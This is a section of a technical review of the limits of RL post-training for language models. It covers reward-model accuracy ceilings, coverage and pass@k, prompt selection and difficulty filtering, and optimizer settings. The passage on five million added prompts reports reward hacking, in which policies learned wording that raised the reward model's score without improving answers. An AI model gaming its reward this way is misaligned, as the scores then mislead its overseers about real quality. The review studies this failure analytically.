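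A team can also ask for more informative labels. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyze datasets that pair a person's choice of the best of $N$ responses with another response. In their simplest case, where the rejected response is drawn separately, going from $N = 2$ to $N = 8$ makes every gap between learned rewards about seven times as wide, so each label gives a clearer signal. But the chosen responses are then mostly high-quality ones, and the data contains few comparisons between middling responses. They recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small one when generating responses is the bottleneck. A person may take longer to choose among eight responses than between two, which would reduce the time saved by needing fewer labels.

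Power laws for reward models can look very regular. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), a typical example, reports a power law relating loss to model size that accounts for 99% of the variation. But the fit is based on five models of at most 1B parameters, and it predicts the reward model's loss, not the policy's quality.

The best recent evidence on policies is from Raychev and colleagues. In their fitted formula, each doubling of the judge's size adds 136 Elo points to the policy's gold rating if the judge answers immediately and 116 if it reasons first. Training the judge for longer helped less reliably. A judge stopped at 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the same judge trained to 82.3%. A high gold rating also doesn't guarantee good writing, since 94% of the stories from one policy at its peak rating began with the same line.

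### The ceiling set by disagreement

Annotators often disagree, so even a perfect reward model can't match every label. How high its accuracy can go depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. Let $m$ be the share of annotators who prefer the more popular response in a pair. The best possible reward model always picks that response, so its expected accuracy is the average of $m$. Two random annotators agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. If they agree on a share $A$ of all pairs, it follows that

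$$A \;\le\; \text{highest possible accuracy} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\sqrt{2A-1}\big).$$

With 80% agreement between annotators, the ceiling on accuracy is between 80% and 89%, and with two-thirds agreement it is between 67% and 79%. The lower end applies when annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the upper end when every pair is equally contentious. The rough estimate of agreement for Meta's character chats was two thirds. Meta's freshly retrained reward models scored 72% to 75%. If agreement was also about two thirds on the comparisons used to score them, and each label came from one annotator, those models may have had little accuracy left to gain.

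A plateau doesn't show that a reward model has reached this ceiling. The highest accuracy in the table of Chatbot Arena votes is 69%, but the Llama-based model from Liu and colleagues scored 77.3% on votes from the same source. That score wasn't adjusted for style, however.

A team needs several labels per pair to estimate the ceiling directly. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) describes a method for emotion labels that should also work for preference labels. The method splits each item's annotators into two groups, estimates the ceiling from one group and scores the model against the other. If a model beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error, the estimate may be too low or test labels may have leaked into training. Suitable preference data already exists. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public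 datasets with several annotations per comparison.

Disagreement among annotators limits a reward model's measured accuracy but not necessarily the policy, although some researchers see it as a limit on preference training as a whole. *CAPE* (2025) puts disagreement at 30% to 50% on subtle tasks and argues that neither better models nor more data can overcome it. But if 79% of annotators prefer the better response in every pair, a reward model that always picks that response scores only 79%, yet its ranking has no errors for the policy to exploit. Random mistakes in the training labels also average out. In the experiment where Aouad and colleagues reversed a third of the labels, the gold reward still grew with more comparisons.

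In that experiment, a single gold reward produced all the labels, so there was one correct order to recover. Human annotators may disagree because they want different things, such as a short answer or a thorough one. With more comparisons, the reward model will then estimate the majority's preference more precisely, but a single score per response still can't match both groups' preferences.

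## When is the starting policy the limit?

Even a flawless reward model can only score the responses that the policy writes, so PPO, RLOO and GRPO can't reinforce a good response that the policy never samples. If the policy writes that response with probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ samples is $1-(1-p)^n$, and the average wait is $1/p$ samples. With $p = 0.001$, the chance is 0.8% in eight samples and 63% in 1,000.

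$p$ falls quickly as solutions get longer. A policy that gets each of ten stages right half the time completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) calls it hopeless to train directly on long problems when the starting policy is competent only over short stretches.

### Pass@k and coverage

Researchers use *pass@k* to measure what a policy can reach. It is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Suppose a starting policy solves each of ten problems 2% of the time, and training raises this to 90% on six of them but lowers it to zero on the other four.

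| $k$ | Starting policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 54.0% |
| 8 | 14.9% | 60.0% |
| 64 | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 60.0% |

The trained policy is far better for a user who wants one answer, but the starting policy can solve more of the problems eventually.

*Coverage* is a more general term for how much probability a policy gives to good responses. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a coverage profile for a model $\hat\pi$ and a target distribution $\pi$ of good responses:

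$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = P_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

The coverage profile is the share of good responses that the model writes at least $N$ times less often than the target does, so lower is better. Suppose the target gives ten responses 10% each, and the model gives eight of them 5% each and the other two 0.01% each. The ratios of target to model probability are 2 for the eight and 1,000 for the other two, so at $N = 100$ the profile is 20%. Chen and colleagues proved that a low profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. The KL divergence from the target averages the logarithms of the same ratios, which can hide a few very large ones. On a graph-reasoning task, KL kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage predicted pass@N better than KL did when $N$ was large.

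### How pretraining predicts the gains

In chess, pretraining loss turned out to be a good guide to the results of RL, despite being closely related to that KL divergence. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models on human chess games, which let them control the training data and check every move. They used ten model sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and trained on between 200 million and 52 billion tokens. For four of the sizes (20M, 50M, 200M and 680M), they took checkpoints from different pretraining budgets, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and ran GRPO on chess puzzles for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. This gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. A policy earned a reward of 1 only if it found every move of a solution.

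Within the range they tested, each tenfold increase in RL compute $C$ added about the same amount to pass@1:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\!\frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{ref}}}.$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a fixed amount of RL compute. $f(L)$ is the performance at $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $g$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Lower loss went with higher performance after RL, with an absolute rank correlation of 0.93 at $10^{16}$ operations of RL compute and 0.99 at $10^{20}$. The gain $g$ had a correlation of 0.84 with $\log T$. For the same number of tokens, larger models improved only slightly faster.

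In this experiment, extra RL added more to a policy with more pretraining, so pretraining and RL compute are complements. As the total compute budget grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% for the 20M model, so the starting policy was the main constraint at small budgets and less of one at larger ones.

The fits cover only puzzles of intermediate difficulty, and they don't separate the effect of more tokens from everything else that changes as pretraining continues. The same pattern appeared in 14 checkpoints of a 1B language model, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, but all came from one pretraining run. The chess models all shared the same data source and recipe, so loss may rank them better than it would rank models from different developers.

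*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied about 7,000 models from many developers. For each level of pretraining compute, it estimated a boundary, the 98th percentile of scores after post-training of any kind. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, pretrained models were already close to this boundary, so post-training can add little to the starting policy. On hard math problems and instruction following, pretrained models were far below the boundary. The math boundary also kept rising over time at the same pretraining compute, so better post-training methods, and not only better starting policies, were still raising it.

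### Does reinforcement learning extend what a model can do?

In the chess study, RL raised pass@1 throughout but barely changed pass@16 for the models larger than 20M. Researchers have disputed since 2025 whether RL can teach a model to solve new problems or only makes answers it already had more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared starting models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on checked rewards. The trained versions did better at pass@1, but the starting models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a math benchmark, a 32B starting model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$.

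Lucky guesses probably don't explain this. Yue and colleagues read the answers to grade-school problems that the models rarely got right, and found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems that the starting model had solved. They also argue that the starting models already contain the trained models' reasoning, because the starting models give it a high probability, but they tested this on only two problems. In contrast, a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers still outperformed its starting model even at large $k$.

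The main evidence on the other side came from ProRL, which trained a 1.5B model for an unusually long time and periodically reset the reference policy. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL's developers report lasting gains in what the model could solve on some hard coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, and plateaus on other tasks and problems.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, then tested the ProRL models question by question, with up to 16,384 samples for each. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never did, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of these changes are due to chance. If a policy solves a question once in $n$ attempts on average, exactly one of two batches of $n$ samples will contain a correct answer 46% of the time. But chance should produce about as many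 gains as losses, and here there were 3.6 times as many losses.

Some of the gains look real. On three types of puzzle, the first ProRL version was still ahead of the starting model at the largest number of samples. More often, RL made the model reliable at tasks it had previously solved only rarely. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised accuracy on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

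Papers also disagree about whether longer training widens coverage. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that RL narrows coverage at first and widens it if training continues. Wu and colleagues found that coverage on two benchmarks grew partway through training but ended below its starting level.

Experiments with artificial tasks give the clearest cases of new ability. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model to rewrite strings one step at a time, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right symbol within 256 tokens. The hardest test problems needed too many single steps to fit within that limit. The starting model solved none of 32 such problems in 1,024 attempts each, but after RL the model reliably solved them within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts that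 combine several steps into one.

This is consistent with the $1/p$ rule because the training problems were easier, and the starting model could already solve some of them. It learned shortcuts from the rewards on those problems, and these also worked on harder ones. A policy therefore has to earn some rewards during training, but it doesn't have to sample a solution to every problem it will eventually solve.

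*Primitives and Paths* shows what happens when the starting policy earns no reward. Its experiments use two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the string and changing its first digit, and reward a model for carrying out a sequence of both. Supervised training taught Qwen3-1.7B to do each operation perfectly on its own. The table shows its pass@1 on sequences before and after RL, by how many worked examples of sequences it had also seen.

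| Examples of sequences | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% |

Gemma 3 1B did better without any examples. It solved no test problems before RL, even with 64 attempts at each, but RL raised its pass@1 to 47.6%. According to its training logs, it had been able to solve 6 of 2,000 training prompts. A starting policy can therefore fail every problem in a test set and still earn enough reward to learn.

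*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also found that the effect of RL depends on difficulty. RL never improved pass@128 on problems as short as those in pretraining. It improved pass@128 on longer problems if the RL training problems were only slightly longer than those in pretraining. *KARL* (2026) reports gains at every number of attempts for information-seeking agents, whose task is much further from ordinary pretraining text.

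*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (August 2026) attributes much of the conflict to how well the starting model fits the task. This seems right. On familiar math benchmarks, RL has mostly made existing answers more reliable and somewhat reduced coverage. On tasks the starting model can only partly do, RL can combine the model's existing skills into new methods. The result from Yue and colleagues describes a set of training runs from 2025, not a general limit on RL.

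When the starting policy earns too few rewards, a small amount of supervised training may fix the problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of their ability, then applied RL, and did this three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The method also selected the problems used for RL, so the solutions may not account for all of the gain.

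### What coverage means for preference rewards

Most of this evidence comes from tasks where a program checks the answer, and it may not carry over to preference training. Unlike a checker, a reward model gives partial credit. A policy can therefore learn from the difference between a poor answer and a fair one, and reach good answers in stages. Rare responses can still be a problem, as when training stalled on a mediocre response in the case Shang and colleagues described.

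Poor coverage also makes a reward model's errors more dangerous. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze methods that select from an unchanged policy's responses using an imperfect reward model. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on the starting policy's responses to a prompt, and let $\pi^*$ be a better policy that the method tries to match. They proved that for any such method, there are cases in which the loss in true reward is at least

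$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

If $\pi^*$ always gives one response, which the starting policy produces with probability $p$, then $C = 1/p$. An error of size $e$ on that response adds only $pe^2$ to the average squared error. With $p = 1/400$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the reward model's score for that response can be off by a full point while its average squared error stays within $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0025$.

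The bound in this example is 0.25. Halving $\varepsilon$ lowers it to 0.125, and so does making the response four times as likely. Doing both lowers it to 0.0625, a reduction of 0.1875, which is less than the 0.25 total of the two separate reductions. On this measure, a better reward model and a starting policy with better coverage are substitutes, because each limits the harm from the other's weakness. But this is a worst-case bound, and losses in a real pipeline may not follow it.

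Coverage also helps explain why on-policy methods can do better than DPO. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO is guaranteed to find the best policy only if its preference data covers every response a policy might give. Online RLHF needs coverage only of responses near the starting policy's. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds a reason to collect comparisons in rounds, since a partly trained policy's responses should cover the best policy's responses better than the original dataset does.

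Experiments that isolate coverage under preference rewards are much harder to find. Most studies compare policies of different sizes, which differ in many ways besides coverage.

### Why larger policies gain less

In experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Hou and colleagues, larger policies gained less from training with a fixed reward model. The simplest explanation is that they start with fewer mistakes to correct. Hou and colleagues' 9B policy averaged 32.3% on the three reasoning benchmarks before training, so its gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. The 200B policy gained 1.9 points, which would be the same share of its errors only if it had started at about 71%. That seems too high for a 2024 model on tests this hard. But the errors that remain in a stronger model are probably harder to fix, so training may remove a smaller share of them.

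In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the gain available within a given KL budget is proportional to the spread of gold reward among the starting policy's responses. If a larger policy writes more uniformly good responses, training would therefore improve it less within the same budget, even if much better responses exist.

Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate rewards are the cause. A reward model might score a weak policy's mistakes accurately but miss the subtler mistakes of a strong one. But the gains also shrank with their 200B reward model, and policy size hardly affected the gap between proxy and gold rewards in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Neither result rules this explanation out, because a 200B model trained on the same labels as a smaller one may be no better at scoring the hardest answers, and Gao and colleagues' policies were small.

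A saturated evaluation is a less likely cause in these two studies. The 9B policy started at only 21% on LiveCodeBench, and Gao and colleagues' gold reward has no fixed maximum. In the chess experiments, strong models did improve more slowly on easy puzzles because they were already near the maximum score. On harder puzzles, larger models improved slightly faster than smaller ones with the same pretraining data. So larger policies don't always gain less, at least when the reward is exact and the test leaves room for improvement.

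The amount of training may also differ. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the 6B policy had not moved as far from its starting point as the 1.2B policy after the same number of steps. If the same was true of the 200B policy, a fixed training schedule would have stopped it too early.

Best-of-N sampling could help separate these explanations without any training. A team would draw the same number of responses from each starting policy and select the best, once with the gold reward and once with the reward model. If the larger policy gains less even with the gold reward, its samples leave less room for improvement. If it gains less only with the reward model, the reward model is too weak to rank its responses.

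## When are the training prompts the limit?

Even a capable policy with a good reward model improves mainly on the kinds of task in its training prompts. A prompt set can have too few prompts, too little variety, the wrong difficulty for the current policy, or prompts whose responses the reward model judges poorly. Collecting more prompts reliably fixes only the first problem. In the 2024 experiments, more prompts helped Hou and colleagues' policies only briefly, and a new mix of prompts lowered Ivison and colleagues' average scores.

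### Five million more prompts

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance added five million prompts, mostly from open sources, to an original set of one million. A model of about 25 billion parameters scored 37.7 overall when trained with PPO on all six million, the same as when trained on the original million. Performance peaked around step 3,500 and then declined. If each step used 512 prompts, a common batch size, the run had used fewer than two million prompts by then. The new prompts would therefore have changed the mix of tasks more than they reduced repetition.

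Shen and colleagues name two obstacles, reward hacking and falling diversity. The policy learned patterns of wording that raised its score without improving the answer, and its responses became steadily more alike during training.

How soon hacking set in depended on the type of reward. On tasks where programs checked answers directly, for example by running code, performance rose throughout training. On other tasks with known solutions, a generative reward model (a language model trained to compare two responses) compared the policy's response with the solution, and performance rose until about step 2,800. On tasks such as creative writing, the reward model compared the response with the best of several from the fine-tuned starting policy, and performance rose only until about step 2,100.

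The generative reward model scores responses from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the response is as good as the reference. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. The researchers read the responses and found that many were worse than the reference, and that the highest-scoring ones showed the most severe reward hacking.

Their selection method, Pre-PPO, removes most of these prompts before the main training run. The 25B model answers the new prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Because typical scores differ between domains, the researchers normalize them within each domain. They then keep the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, about 500,000, add them to the original million and train again. The policy still has room to improve on low-scoring prompts and probably hasn't learned to exploit the reward model on them.

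They also changed the order of training, starting with coding prompts alone, then adding math and finally everything else, so the policy learned from the most reliable rewards first. The table compares the combination of both changes with ordinary PPO on the original million prompts.

| Model | Evaluation | Original prompts | Both changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25B | First test set | 37.7 | 38.8 | +1.1 |
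| 25B | Harder test set | 23.9 | 25.1 | +1.2 |
| 150B | First test set | 49.7 | 50.8 | +1.1 |
| 150B | Harder test set | 34.0 | 35.4 | +1.4 |
| 150B | Human ratings | 64.4 | 67.6 | +3.2 |

The harder test set is the fairer comparison because the researchers used the first one to pick the best checkpoint of each run, though the two sets share some prompts. Most of the gain came from selecting prompts. On the harder set, Pre-PPO alone brought the 150B model to 35.1, and changing the order added only 0.3 because losses elsewhere offset gains in coding and science.

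Raising the share of new prompts used from 10% to 20% or 50% made the results worse. Shen and colleagues conclude that good prompts are scarce. But each increase also added prompts with higher scores, so the experiment changed both the number of prompts and their quality. A run with a random 10% of the new prompts would show how much of the gain came from choosing low-scoring ones, but they don't report one.

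Putting the rejected math and logic prompts back improved performance slightly, so most of the harm seems to have come from the creative-writing and role-play prompts. On those tasks, the reward model gave clearly different scores only to responses with very different wording, whereas the checkers could distinguish two nearly identical answers. More creative-writing prompts would therefore have helped little until the reward model could score responses to them more accurately.

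### Prompts without a signal

A prompt can suit the reward perfectly and still teach the policy nothing, as when all the responses in a GRPO group pass or all fail. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$ and writes $G$ responses, the chance of this is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G,$$

as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) notes. The table shows how quickly it grows as a prompt becomes very easy or very hard.

| Success rate | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
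|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 20% or 80% | 16.8% | 2.8% | Under 0.01% |
| 5% or 95% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 1% or 99% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |

If a policy solves each of 10,000 prompts 95% of the time, and each prompt is sampled eight times in a pass, only about 3,400 prompts will get both right and wrong answers and so contribute. In *LongZero* (2026), where models wrote their own questions about long documents, Qwen3-8B gave both right and wrong answers to only 13.1% of its questions. The questions it always failed were often defective, for instance because two documents gave conflicting facts.

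Prompts without a signal can still affect training through the KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a run on 190 math problems that a 1.5B model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts. The KL penalty dominated the updates and mainly kept the policy near its starting point.

However, a missing signal doesn't explain every prompt that a policy is slow to learn. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined 156 prompts that looked unlearnable. On average, they contributed to 2.14 updates per run, compared with 3.13 for learnable prompts and 5.26 for easy ones. But 35 of the 156 contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt, and the policy still improved slowly on them.

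A learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so a prompt rarely loses its signal completely. The variance of a prompt's scores corresponds to $p(1-p)$, the variance of a pass-or-fail reward. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong et al., 2025) measures how much a policy can learn from a prompt by the KL divergence between the starting policy and the ideal trained policy. If the scores follow a normal distribution with variance $s^2$, this divergence is $s^2/(2\beta^2)$, where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. The policy can therefore learn little from a prompt whose scores barely differ, and under GRPO such a prompt may contribute mostly noise.

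For pass-or-fail rewards, Bae and colleagues claim that the divergence is at least $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$, which is largest at $p=0.5$. This is a good approximation when $\beta$ is large, but it isn't a lower bound. With $p=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the claimed minimum is 12.5 nats, but the true value is 4.3. At that $\beta$, the divergence is largest when the policy succeeds about 10% of the time, because a hard prompt leaves more to learn. The better argument for prompts of medium difficulty is that they speed up training, because they rarely waste a group of samples and, other things being equal, give GRPO its largest updates.

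### Filtering by difficulty

Bae and colleagues tested filtering on a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B model, using GRPO with 16 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. Their filter kept only prompts on which the current policy's success rate fell within a band such as 20% to 80%, and drew more prompts until the batch was full. Plain GRPO averaged 26.3 on five math benchmarks, and a balanced band added 4.2 points. Filtering once before training, with difficulty estimates from the initial model or a larger one, gave averages of only 26.3 to 28.4. The gain at 7B was 4.5 points. (The reported 10-point gain on the AIME benchmark at 3B is three problems out of 30.)

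Filtering during training probably works better because a prompt's difficulty changes as the policy improves, but it also takes more compute. If every prompt had a 95% success rate, a team sampling eight responses to each would have to try about three prompts for each one it kept. Some methods reduce this extra compute by predicting which prompts will be useful. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a method called GRESO skips prompts based on their past rewards and needs up to 3.35 times fewer responses for results of the same quality.

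The best band of success rates may not be symmetrical around 50%. *ReNCE* (2026), which uses a different training loss, did better when it kept only prompts with at least half of the responses wrong than when it dropped only prompts whose responses all got the same reward. It also permanently removed prompts once the policy solved them more than 80% of the time. A prompt with a 95% success rate and one with a 5% success rate give a signal equally often, but the harder one has much more room for improvement.

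### Reusing prompts and varying them

A team with few prompts can reuse them many times. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on math problems with GRPO. They kept the total number of training examples fixed and varied how often each problem appeared. Up to 25 repetitions did no significant harm, but 100 led to overfitting. At 25 repetitions, 50,000 training examples would require only 2,000 different problems.

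Reusing prompts works better here than reusing comparisons did for the reward models of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which gained little from training on the same comparisons again. In on-policy training, the policy generates new responses each time a prompt is repeated. A small drop in performance could have gone unnoticed, though, since the 7B models' scores varied between repeated runs with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The problems had also been filtered for duplicates and difficulty, and the rewards came from a checker. With a learned reward, repetition might give the policy more chances to exploit the same scoring errors.

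It also matters which prompts a team reuses. *Prompt replay* (2026) favoured prompts with success rates near 50%. This sped up early progress, but with heavy reuse the policy levelled off sooner and ended up no better than the baseline. The paper also warns against testing such methods only on Qwen2.5-Math, which can improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness.

Variety affects both the stability of training and what the policy learns. Suppose a batch has $n$ prompts with $m$ responses each. The variance of its gradient estimate is

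$$\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{nm},$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the ideal update differs from prompt to prompt and $V_{\text{within}}$ how much it varies between responses to one prompt. For a fixed total $nm$, going from one response per prompt to eight multiplies the $V_{\text{between}}$ term by eight. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) confirmed that fewer prompts with more responses gave noisier gradients, especially when the prompts came from several domains. GRPO and RLOO need at least two responses per prompt, however.

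More stable gradients don't help with tasks that are missing from the prompts. After math training, Tan and colleagues' models improved on other math benchmarks but hardly changed on code and science, and some of the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles.

### Choosing prompts for DPO

In DPO, choosing a prompt also means choosing the pair of responses that comes with it. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sample five responses to each prompt, score them with a reward model and calculate the *preference variance*, the average of

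$$\big(\sigma(r_i-r_j)-\tfrac12\big)^2$$

over all pairs of different responses. It is near zero for a question such as "Are you an AI assistant?", whose answers are nearly all alike, and can't exceed 0.25.

Training on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance gave length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates that averaged 1.9 points above those from a random half, across two models and two datasets. The half with the lowest variance averaged 0.7 points below random. In another experiment, training on the 10% of UltraFeedback's prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full set, but that experiment did not include a random 10% for comparison.

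The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. One theorem bounds DPO's gradient using the preference variance calculated from the policy's own implicit reward. That variance is zero at the start of training, because the policy and the reference are identical, yet DPO still gets a nonzero gradient from the labels.

In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) selected prompts by average reward, treating a low average as a sign of difficulty. They built each DPO pair from the best and worst of five responses from the policy. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates, in percent.

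| Starting policy | Hardest quarter of prompts | Same number of easier prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, fine-tuned | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 34.3 | 34.8 |

Easier prompts added 5.3 points for Tülu but only 0.5 for Llama, a cross-difference of about −4.9, so easier prompts and a stronger starting policy look like substitutes. Tülu scored 38.9% when trained with the easiest 30% of prompts, compared with 34.4% for the full set and 33.5% for a random 30%. The researchers chose that 30% using the same benchmark, which probably exaggerates the gain, but the score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, also rose. Ordering the prompts from easy to hard didn't help, and neither did improving the chosen responses for the hard prompts, even with responses from a 70B model.

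*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Selective DPO, which filters preference pairs instead of prompts. It trains models on half of the data, then drops the pairs in the other half on which those models have the highest loss. The best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a 3B model to 81% for a 14B model. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help, so wrong labels didn't seem to be the main problem.

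Other studies recommend nearly the opposite. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps the pairs that an already trained policy is least able to distinguish. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, assume that poor prompts produce responses of widely varying quality, so they filter out prompts with large reward gaps or very poor rejected responses. With this filter, they raised Llama 3.3 70B Instruct from 67.5 to 82.9 on Arena-Hard. When a prompt's scores vary widely, a team can't tell from the variance alone whether the prompt separates good answers from bad ones or is so vague that the quality of the answers is mostly luck.

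Pre-PPO also differs from Xiao and colleagues' method in favoring prompts with low scores rather than high ones, but the two sets of scores mean different things. ByteDance's reward model for Pre-PPO compared each response with a reference, so a very high score was suspicious. Xiao and colleagues compared average scores across prompts, although Bradley–Terry training doesn't make scores comparable from one prompt to the next. GPT-4o's difficulty ratings did mostly agree with theirs. The policies and training also differed. An 8B policy in a short DPO run may be unable to use hard prompts, while a 25B policy in a long PPO run has time to exploit the easy ones.

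### Signs in the training logs

A benchmark plateau looks much the same whichever property of the prompts causes it, but the training logs can help tell the causes apart. To compare training and held-out prompts, a team has to set some prompts aside and score the policy's responses to them with the same reward used in training.

| Sign | Likely problem | Would more prompts help? |
|---|---|---|
| Most groups of responses all pass | The policy has outgrown the prompts | Only harder ones |
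| Most groups all fail | The prompts are too hard or defective | Only easier, valid ones |
| Reward rises on training prompts but not on held-out ones | Too few prompts, repeated too often | Yes |
| Reward rises on both, but human ratings fall | The reward model misjudges the responses | Not until the reward is fixed |
| Some skills improve while others stall | The prompts lack variety | Only ones for the missing skills |

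These numbers depend on how the team samples. A prompt with a 5% success rate produces at least one correct answer in 34% of groups of eight but 96% of groups of 64. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends reporting the model, number of responses, temperature and date with any estimate of difficulty. The numbers also depend on the optimizer. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a larger share of the same prompts kept producing at least one correct answer under a method that gives more weight to hard prompts than under GRPO or RLOO.

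Filtering can also hide progress. If a filter keeps only prompts with success rates between 20% and 80%, the average reward on those prompts may stay near 50% however much the policy improves. The team can avoid this by recording success rates before filtering.

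## When are the optimizer settings the limit?

Optimizer settings can make a pipeline level off early even when it has a good reward, a capable policy and suitable prompts. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B model on math problems and changed only the numerical precision of its last layer. Higher precision raised the pass rate they projected for unlimited training from 52% to 61%. A team that had only the lower-precision run might have blamed the model or the problems.

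The table lists the settings that matter most.

| Setting | What it controls | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Size of each change to the weights | Slow training | Unstable training |
| KL coefficient | Pull toward the starting policy | Overoptimization, less varied responses | Too little room to improve |
| Batch size | Responses per update | Noisy updates | Fewer updates for the same compute |
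| Samples per prompt | Responses compared with one another | Poor advantage estimates | Fewer different prompts per batch |
| Number of steps | Length of training | Training ends before the policy stops improving | Overoptimization or wasted compute |
| Clipping threshold | How far one batch can change a token's probability | Useful rare tokens gain probability slowly | Unstable updates |
| Sampling delay | Updates between sampling a response and training on it | Idle hardware | Training on responses the policy no longer writes |

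### A curve for reward against compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out which settings matter in long runs. They used about 53,000 math problems with automatically checked answers, and measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had held out. To each run they fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R(C)$ is the pass rate after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A change to the optimizer can therefore raise the ceiling or get the policy to the same ceiling sooner.

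The first row of the table below uses $R_0 = 50$, $A = 70$ and $B = 1$. The second row is for a slower recipe with a ceiling of 80 and a $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ five times as large. Compute is in multiples of the first recipe's $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$.

| Compute | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 70 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| Ceiling of 80, slower | 51.9 | 55.0 | 61.3 | 69.3 | 75.3 |

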